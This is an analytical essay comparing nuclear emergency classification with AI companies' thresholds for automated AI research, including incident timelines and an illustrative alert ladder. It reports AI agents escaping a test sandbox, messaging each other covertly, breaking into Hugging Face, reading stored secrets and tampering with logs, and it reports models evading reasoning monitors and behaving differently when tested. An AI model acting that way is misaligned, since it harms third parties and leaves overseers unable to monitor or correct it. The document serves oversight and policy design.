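That would usually be ample time to move people a short distance. Near Fukushima Daiichi, officials confirmed about three hours after the government's evacuation order that everyone within 3 kilometers had left. But officials get the full 10 hours only if the crew recognizes the accident when it begins. If the crew takes eight hours to recognize it, officials have two. Early classification is more important with a smaller planning zone because officials outside the plant have done less preparation.

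### The rule changes of 2026

In March 2026, the NRC issued Part 53, a new licensing route for commercial reactors of any type. Its emergency preparedness clause, 10 CFR 53.855, lets owners choose between 10 CFR 50.160 and the older rules.

On May 1, the agency proposed separate licensing requirements for microreactors and other reactors with similar risks. The proposal would let a manufacturer submit standard operating programs for approval along with its reactor design. If those programs included a classification scheme, identical reactors could share thresholds, as NEI has long wanted for similar plants. A miscalculated threshold could then affect all of them.

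The July proposal goes further and would open 10 CFR 50.160 to every reactor, including large plants already operating. According to the NRC, planning zones would generally extend about 2 to 10 miles. Reactors that produce less than 300 megawatts of heat could, without an extensive analysis, have a zone that ends at the site boundary, and any owner could ask for a case-by-case decision. An operating plant that wanted to change its zone would need the state, local and tribal authorities to agree before it applied.

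The NRC does not discuss the 15-minute limits in its explanation of the emergency planning changes. A large plant that switched to 10 CFR 50.160 would no longer be subject to the rules that contain them. For plants that stayed under Appendix E but had no planning zone beyond the site, the NRC would decide case by case how far parts of the appendix applied, and those decisions might also affect the time limits.

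Owners would still have to check whether a change to classification made the emergency plan less effective. For parts of the plan the NRC considers less significant to risk, they would only have to check that the plan still met the rules.

Two other possible changes could weaken classification indirectly. The NRC is considering exercises every three or four years instead of every two, possibly with extra drills in between. When it moved from annual exercises to the present schedule in 1996, several commenters worried that plant staff and local responders would lose their skills. The agency also proposes to stop requiring people with no direct responsibility for the emergency program to review all of it. It calls these reviews redundant because its own inspectors oversee the program, but it is also cutting its inspections.

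Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December, the NRC had apparently not finalized either the microreactor proposal or the July proposal.

### The dispute over smaller zones

The strongest argument for scaling, made in the McKenna petition, is that an evacuation can do more harm than the radiation it avoids. If a small reactor could expose its neighbors to only 0.2 rem, evacuating everyone within 10 miles would put frail people at risk for little benefit. Cost is a weaker argument, since the NRC estimated that the 2023 rule would save the industry and the agency only $8 million to $15 million in total.

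The NRC also argues that its proposed zones fit international standards. The IAEA recommends that the area for urgent action before a release extend 3 to 5 kilometers from a large reactor and 0.5 to 3 kilometers from many smaller ones. These distances support a small area for immediate evacuation, but they do not necessarily justify ending planning beyond it. Japan, for example, plans to shelter people well outside its evacuation area.

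The 2020 draft of the small-reactor rule drew 2,212 submissions, of which 2,087 were form letters or close to it. Commenters included state, local and tribal governments. One asked whether the limit of 1,000 megawatts applied to each reactor module or to the whole site, and the NRC decided that it applied to each module. Twelve modules of 250 megawatts could therefore use the rules for small reactors while together producing as much heat as a large one. This matters most if an earthquake or flood damages several modules at once, as the tsunami did to reactors at Fukushima.

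Another commenter wanted plants to tell response organizations on and off the site about radiation levels, core damage and releases. The NRC instead required reports to "applicable response personnel", which leaves more discretion over who outside the plant receives the details.

State emergency officials are mainly concerned about how well they could respond without a dedicated emergency plan. The NRC relies on their general ability to handle disasters. As evidence that they can keep contaminated food and water from the public without a fixed zone, it cites three disease outbreaks, involving spinach in 2006, eggs in 2010 and fungal meningitis in 2012. The meningitis came from contaminated steroid injections, not food. More importantly, a food recall can take days or weeks, so it is weak evidence that a county could evacuate a neighborhood in a few hours.

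The dose calculation is also imprecise. The NRC says that for doses below 25 rem, the variability in such calculations can be on the order of kilometers. The 0.6-mile zone in the table above is only about one kilometer wide. The agency therefore says that 1 rem is not a limit at the edge of a zone, and that an owner need not show that every accident would stay below it.

This is a sensible way to treat an uncertain calculation, but it means that people outside the site could still need protection even if the reactor has no emergency zone there. The July proposal would also allow reactors in more densely populated areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. More people could then live near a reactor that had no dedicated plan for them.

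### Setting thresholds without operating history

Owners of existing plants know what their instruments normally show and which faults are common. The owner of a plant with a new design has to start with calculations, laboratory tests of fuel and equipment, and any experience from similar reactors. At Fort St. Vrain, for example, water repeatedly leaked into the helium coolant, a fault for which a scheme for water-cooled reactors would have no threshold.

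Demonstration reactors can provide some of the missing evidence. An October 2026 final rule lets applicants use analyses and test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War authorized. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must identify any differences from those reactors in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

A few years of operation can show how radioactive the coolant normally is, which helps an owner set an Alert threshold high enough to avoid false alarms. It reveals much less about rare accidents. With no serious accident in a given number of years, the highest accident rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly:

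Rate per year = 3 / years of operation

Five years without an accident would be consistent with an accident rate as high as 0.6 a year. Showing from experience alone that the rate was below one in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 reactor-years without an accident.

Dose thresholds are the easiest to carry over to new designs, because 1 rem has the same effect on a person whatever reactor it came from. But they are crossed late in an accident, so a new design also needs thresholds based on its own barriers and cooling systems. Where there is little evidence, the owner could set the Alert thresholds low at first and raise them with experience. A General Emergency threshold needs more care, because setting it too low could lead to an unnecessary evacuation.

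## How AI capability thresholds are set and acted on

AI developers publish their capability thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. Some thresholds concern misuse, such as a model's ability to help amateurs make biological weapons. The closest counterpart to an emergency action level is the threshold for AI that automates AI research. If AI systems did much of the work of building better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement, their capabilities could grow faster than companies or governments could respond.

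### What three companies have written down

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have such a threshold. The table compares the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025 and version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from September 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

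| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the condition? | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost; or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | High: each researcher gains the equivalent of a mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a "superhuman research-scientist", or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI speeds up progress well beyond historical rates; or it can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost |
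| What evidence counts? | Trends, evaluations and forecasts, with no fixed test | Evaluations and expert judgement | Early-warning evaluations and expert judgement |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance councils |
| How fast? | No deadline for deciding; 30 days to publish an analysis after finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | No deadline | No deadline |
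| What must follow? | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment assessments and risk reports | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A response plan and stronger security |
| Who hears? | The public, through redacted reports; at least 200 employees see the full ones | The public, mainly through reports on new models | Governments, if Google sees a serious unmitigated risk to the public |

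The conditions resemble initiating conditions more than EALs. "Dramatic acceleration" describes the problem in general terms, as "a challenge to core cooling" does at a reactor, but none of the three companies has published exact readings that would show whether the condition has been met.

OpenAI attaches the strictest consequence, a halt at Critical, but outsiders have little way of checking when it applies. The critical essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only tracked risk without an outside evaluator in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, and objects that OpenAI never defined which safeguards would be good enough at Critical. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold for cyberattacks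 worked if this attack did not reach Critical.

In 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities and told the public the next day. Most of the delay with AI thresholds is likely to come before a company reaches such a conclusion, while it is still working out what its evidence means.

### What it takes to double AI progress

Anthropic's second condition is the most precise of the three companies' thresholds. It is met if Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic compares the pace with two baselines: the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models while AI contributed little.

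In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two years of progress in one year would be a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that new algorithms depend about equally on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments. To make algorithms improve three times as fast without more computing power, a company would then need nine times as much labor, the square of the speedup. Her range is roughly four to nine times as much labor at first, rising to perhaps ten after some months because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner.

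AI could therefore double researchers' productivity long before it doubled the overall pace of progress. A company that based its threshold on the pace of progress would reach it much later than one that based it on productivity. Until April 2026, Anthropic's wording could mean either measure.

### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic has revised this threshold several times as its models approached it.

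| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI research, and replaced tests chosen in advance with a case that a model is far enough below each threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests change often |
| March 2025 | Split the threshold into two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up progress | To make clear which capabilities would require which safeguards |
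| February 2026 | Rewrote the policy, with a single threshold, and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry | If one developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace |
| April 2026 | Specified that overall progress must double, rather than researchers' productivity | Readers had pointed out the ambiguity |
| July 2026 | Excluded cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes | The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement |

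On February 10, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of the two levels, but acknowledged that ruling that level out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, the February rewrite of the policy removed that level.

The rewrite also changed what Anthropic must do when a model passes a threshold. Under the May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy such a model only with the required safeguards in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in limited circumstances. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model. Another is when it has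 strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for their own safety, and it has not yet matched them. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the revision as a matter of trust, including whether Anthropic had benefited from promises it then abandoned. In *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the advocacy group Future of Life Institute accuses the company of removing key tripwires. That is partly right, because Anthropic dropped the lower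 level and the automatic consequences, but it kept a threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is a good reason to want rules that bind everyone, but a weaker reason to drop the lower level, because an early warning need not require a pause. A nuclear plant can declare an Unusual Event with little disruption because that class does not require an evacuation.

The July change is easier to defend on its merits, because a steady pace of progress would not mean that AI was improving itself ever faster. But it took effect a week before the assessment date of Anthropic's next risk report. A plant owner would need the NRC's approval for any rewording of an EAL that weakened the emergency plan. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent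 body that helps choose the board.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to modify or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would rather companies honored their thresholds even then. NEI raised or deleted thresholds for similar reasons in Revision 7, but regulators reviewed the draft over several years, and no plant was about to cross the thresholds being changed.

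### The determination of November 2026

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of Anthropic's filing for its planned sale of shares to the public. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On November 10, it disclosed that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold."

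In the days before, outside researchers had disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had estimated that progress was accelerating by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from the private version of the report that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in this work, concluded from a second METR report, published the same day, that Anthropic had already crossed it.

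If the threshold was crossed by July 15, Anthropic took at least 118 days to determine this. A factor of 1.97 is so close to a doubling that a small measurement error could change the result, so a dispute lasting some months is understandable. The lower level that Anthropic dropped in February might have triggered preparations during that time.

Anthropic based its determination on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Emergency directors at nuclear plants also act on forecasts, and doing so is sensible for AI research because a faster trend shows up in test results only after the research that produced it is finished.

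The forecast is hard for anyone else to check. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Nuclear plants also keep some security thresholds secret, but the NRC can read them, whereas METR saw Anthropic's evidence only because the company agreed to show it.

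Earlier in the year, METR had concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic did not adequately support the February report's claim that the risk was very low.

It is also unclear what actions the determination triggered. According to Zinner, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports. Its policy lists work to do once the threshold is reached, including keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by staff or models. The policy sets no deadline for much of this work.

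Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold. This safeguard may not apply yet, because on a literal reading, a determination about future models does not make any current model highly capable. The policy does not require Anthropic to tell a government that it has reached the threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors learned of the determination because a company selling shares has to keep its filings accurate.

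### What the law requires after an incident

Laws set firmer deadlines, but mostly for reporting harm or a dangerous failure that has already occurred.

| Rule | Deadline for the report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
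| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that a safety incident has occurred | The state |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The EU code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved. They vary with the kind of harm, whereas American nuclear plants have the same 15-minute deadline for every emergency class.

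California's definition of an incident comes closest to covering a warning sign. It includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. But a company that finds its AI has doubled the pace of research, without such deception or an accident, has no incident to report under any of these rules.

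### What the law requires because of a capability

Duties that depend on what a model can do are weaker. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes 10²⁵ computing operations, or once the developer knows that it will. Like an EAL, this threshold is exact and has a deadline, but it measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's ability to do research. Leading models passed it years ago, so passing it no longer distinguishes an alarming new model from an ordinary one.

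California requires large developers to publish a safety framework with thresholds and to follow it. They must also send the state summaries, by default every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Before the public sees a model, the state could learn from these summaries that AI has begun to automate research. But a quarterly summary can arrive almost three months after the development it describes, and the law lets each company set its own thresholds.

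The legal duty to follow a framework may also not cover the thresholds described above. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in separate compliance documents. OpenAI also has a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It has no separate tier for AI self-improvement, though this may come under loss of control.

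At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Because the trigger is a planned release, the framework could miss a model that a company uses only for its own research. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The government can evidently act quickly on a capability, but developers and the public cannot tell in advance what would prompt it to act. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

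### Proposals for graded alerts

Few people have proposed graded government alerts for the automation of AI research, and the nuclear emergency classes have had little visible influence on the debate. Most proposals have either a single trigger or no precise trigger.

*Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. The slowdown would be a strong response to one event, with no lower stages. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improvement now and to push for laws that require its competitors to do the same. Such a ban would need a definition of what it prohibits, but not warning levels.

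*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further toward a system that governments could run. It outlines a law with risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to control the overall pace of AI. The embedded evaluators would have access like that of employees, making them similar to the NRC's resident inspectors. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. A speed limit would be a threshold on the rate of progress, and regulators could in principle add warning levels below it. Amodei also welcomes the White House's new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the two governments could use to send alerts if they agreed on what should trigger one.

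Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic's current policy contains the beginnings of a graded scheme. In it, Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding measures attached. The full automation of entry-level research, the threshold it dropped in February, would be one candidate.

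## What a nuclear-style trigger would require of AI indicators

A shift manager can act on an emergency action level (EAL) within minutes because engineers did most of the reasoning beforehand. They worked out how a reading relates to harm, how wrong the instrument might be, and what people should do once the reading crosses the threshold. The instruments run continuously, outsiders check the scheme, and crews practice using it. AI companies now measure the automation of their own research in several ways, but none of these measurements has all the qualities an EAL depends on.

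### Linking a reading to harm

At a plant, a formula converts a vent reading into a dose, and EPA estimates convert the dose into a cancer risk. For AI research, a similar chain would run from a test score to the share of research that AI can do, then to the pace of progress, and finally to harm. On the last step, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Technical primer*, published on November 30, 2026, that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. AISI also sees reasons progress might slow. Nobody has a formula for how much danger a doubling of the pace would add.

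The first step is uncertain too. The best-known measure of AI agents is METR's time horizon, the time skilled people need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and have reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Models do worse when the work requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

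In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) tested research ability more directly. They gave two models 3,000 hours each on graphics processors (GPUs) to invent a training method, then compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after adjusting for its slower training. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, so researchers had to check the models' claims by hand.

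Anthropic thinks AI could speed up research a great deal without such inventions. Its *When AI builds itself* argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. If Anthropic is right, a threshold should depend mainly on engineering work, but tests like Owen and Bye's matter more if original ideas are the bottleneck. A scheme could use both, much as a plant uses both barrier and dose thresholds.

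### How accurate the readings are

The table shows the main indicators from 2026. The figures on code and staff output come from *When AI builds itself*, and the share of work led by Claude comes from a post Anthropic published in September. The last row is METR's estimate, as summarized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Indicator | Reading | Main source of error |
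|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of public models | Up to 27 hours, November | Few long tasks, and uncertain human times |
| Share of Anthropic's new code that Claude wrote | More than 80 percent, May | Measures quantity, not value |
| Code per Anthropic engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times, second quarter | The same |
| Staff's estimate of their output with AI, compared with none | 4 times, March (median of 130 people) | People judging their own work |
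| Share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude led | 26 percent, August | Anthropic's own models did the rating |
| Pace of AI progress at Anthropic, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | Range of roughly 1.3 to 3 |

Anthropic says its code count almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In an October securities filing, it reported that code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If it used the same method for its earlier figure, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and it is hard to believe that research itself sped up that much.

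The 26 percent figure, which was below 1 percent in February, is closer to what a threshold should measure. But when a company replaces the model that does the rating, the new one may rate the same work differently. Plants check a gauge against a known standard, and the equivalent here would be for people to rate a sample of the same work each time.

METR's estimate of the pace is the most useful of these indicators for setting a threshold because it has a published error range, which runs from about two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times it. If later estimates have similar errors, a true doubling would be barely plausible at an estimate of 1.3 and nearly certain only at about 3. Estimates in between could lead to the kind of dispute that followed Anthropic's August report. A company could avoid much of that dispute by starting to prepare at 1.3.

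Time horizon estimates have larger errors. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current doubling rate, time horizons would take about 13 months to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end. METR has since added longer tasks.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A threshold could therefore use the doubling time, though measuring a change in it takes several models and some months.

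Equal steps in time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no scale of AI capability has even steps the way degrees Celsius do, although scores can usually rank models. Ranking is enough for a single threshold, but a scheme with several levels also needs a measure of distance, because people at one level have to judge how close they are to the next.

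### How long a reading takes

Some AI tests are quick enough to run daily. One task in Vals AI's *RSI Index* gives a model 24 hours of experiments on one GPU to find a better way of compressing text, and software scores the result. A run with Claude Fable 5.2 cost $443. Owen and Bye's test is much slower. Its 3,000 GPU-hours of computing take about 16 days on eight GPUs, not counting the time needed to check the write-up.

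New tests are also expensive to build. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Until someone funds harder tasks, the best models may exceed what the tests can measure. Earlier in 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what it could then measure. NEI would not accept such an "off-scale high" reading as an EAL at a plant.

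Capability readings don't need to arrive within 15 minutes, however. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by only about 4 or 5 percent in a week, so a deadline of a few days would usually be fast enough. The exception is a new model that is suddenly much more capable, a possibility that Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation of its analysis. Companies should therefore take a reading before they let staff or other agents use a new model. A deadline of days would be too slow for agents that are already running, because they can do harm within minutes.

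### Models that adapt to the test

Measuring the water level in a reactor does not change it, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and was sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes a good test result hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagree about whether this was because training had improved them or because they knew they were being tested.

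Models can also learn the answers to a test. By the time Owen and Bye finished their report, newer models had probably seen the human method in training, and GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing it. A test of discovery may therefore be useful for only a few months, whereas a plant can use the same temperature threshold for decades.

Agents may interfere with the instruments. In *Brief independent investigation*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, they also tried to tamper with logs. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) thinks that current models are still fairly bad at hiding what they do, but wants companies to protect their logs and monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical systems.

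The closest nuclear precedent is an armed attack. The NRC moved the thresholds for attacks outward so that plants respond without waiting for evidence of damage. AI companies could likewise act when an agent first leaves its permitted area.

### The case for events as triggers

Nuclear thresholds are less exact than they look. A change in the weather can make the dose that corresponds to a given monitor reading ten times higher or lower, which is a larger error than METR's range for the pace of AI progress. At Fukushima, a gauge showed that water covered the fuel when the fuel was already exposed. The American scheme handles such errors by using several kinds of evidence and, in some cases, specifying what the crew should assume when a reading is missing.

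Many EALs are triggered by plant conditions rather than measured harm. For example, a crew can see that the plant has had no AC power for 15 minutes without predicting whether the core will melt. AI companies could write similar thresholds for agents that break out of a test environment, agents that communicate without permission, and monitoring that stops working. These thresholds would not require agreement on how close AI is to automating research.

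Event thresholds show that a company is losing control of its agents, but they would not reveal that it had doubled the pace of research with agents that never broke a rule. They also work only if someone notices the event. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed the fourth, which dated from January 2026 and came to light in August.

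Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, and a closer review by Claude found no further cases as serious. Treating every such sign as an emergency would have produced millions of false alarms, so a trigger based on an event needs as careful a definition as one based on a radiation reading.

### What came first at Hugging Face

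The July 2026 break-in shows how early such events can appear. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models could reach Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages. Agents in separate tests used it to leave each other messages and then to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers. The chronology comes from OpenAI's technical report, and times are in UTC.

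| Date | What people could observe | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The information does not reach the leaders who later handle the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | A security tool detects a scan of the internal network, and responders trace it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
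| July 4 to 6 | Artifactory fails, and responders find that someone has taken administrator control | They rebuild it and tell its developer, JFrog, about the flaw |
| July 7 | | Tests resume, and agents are online again the next day |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not know |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a breach | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer |
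| July 19, 12:03 p.m. | A security tool detects unusual use of Artifactory credentials | Staff investigate |
| July 19, 5:37 p.m. | | Staff begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | Staff find credentials that link the two incidents | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | | OpenAI tells the public |

The alert on June 27 came two weeks before the break-in. The staff who handled it knew that agents were using a package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They had no written rule requiring them to stop the test in that situation, so they used their judgement. Nine days after the break-in began, and four days after Hugging Face had announced the breach, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents might be responsible.

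The delay on July 19 was shorter, but in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests, agents still read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created an administrator account.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response." Hindsight makes those signals look clearer than they were. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed fairly constant, while more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A threshold based on the serious cases would have given a clearer warning than one that counted every unauthorized message.

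### Response, verification and drills

OpenAI has since adopted a rule much like the nuclear time limit. Its monitors read models' reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, just as doubt does not extend the time limit at a plant. OpenAI also aims to send notifications within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the pause rule had applied to the alert on July 19, the pause would have come by about 1:03 p.m., before agents read the secrets at 2:43.

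Detecting a problem quickly is not enough. In another case that Rein cites, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI is now developing tools to stop tests faster, written triggers that match the response to the severity of the behavior, and rules on who can pause or restart work.

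Outside checks depend on what the company allows. METR's October review examined misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. The review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication but requested no redactions. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

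After the break-in, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings in May and June, which matter most for an early trigger, came before that period.

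More access would not settle every question. METR saw extensive private data for its November assessment of the pace of research, but much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. An NRC inspector can compare a recorded voltage with a written limit, and outside evaluators of AI need an equally definite criterion, agreed on before they see the data.

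AI companies could run unusually realistic drills by replaying records of real incidents. OpenAI ran its current monitoring system on records from July and found that it would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The test was favorable because OpenAI had used lessons from the same incident to improve the monitor. It also tested only the software, whereas in June the software raised an alert and people decided to carry on. A better drill would give the staff on duty an unannounced, ambiguous alert and see whether they stopped the work in time.

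### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below is an illustration made for this reference, and no company or government has adopted it. Either kind of indicator is enough to reach a level, and if indicators point to different levels, the highest one applies. "OPEN" marks a cell that nobody can yet fill properly.

| Level | Capability indicator | Event indicator | Time limit | Who declares | Response |
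|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, like an Unusual Event | An outside estimate puts AI progress at 1.3 times the baseline pace | Agents get online or message each other without permission | 7 days for an estimate; 30 minutes for an event | The company's safety lead on duty | Save the logs, tell managers and outside evaluators, and look for similar behavior elsewhere |
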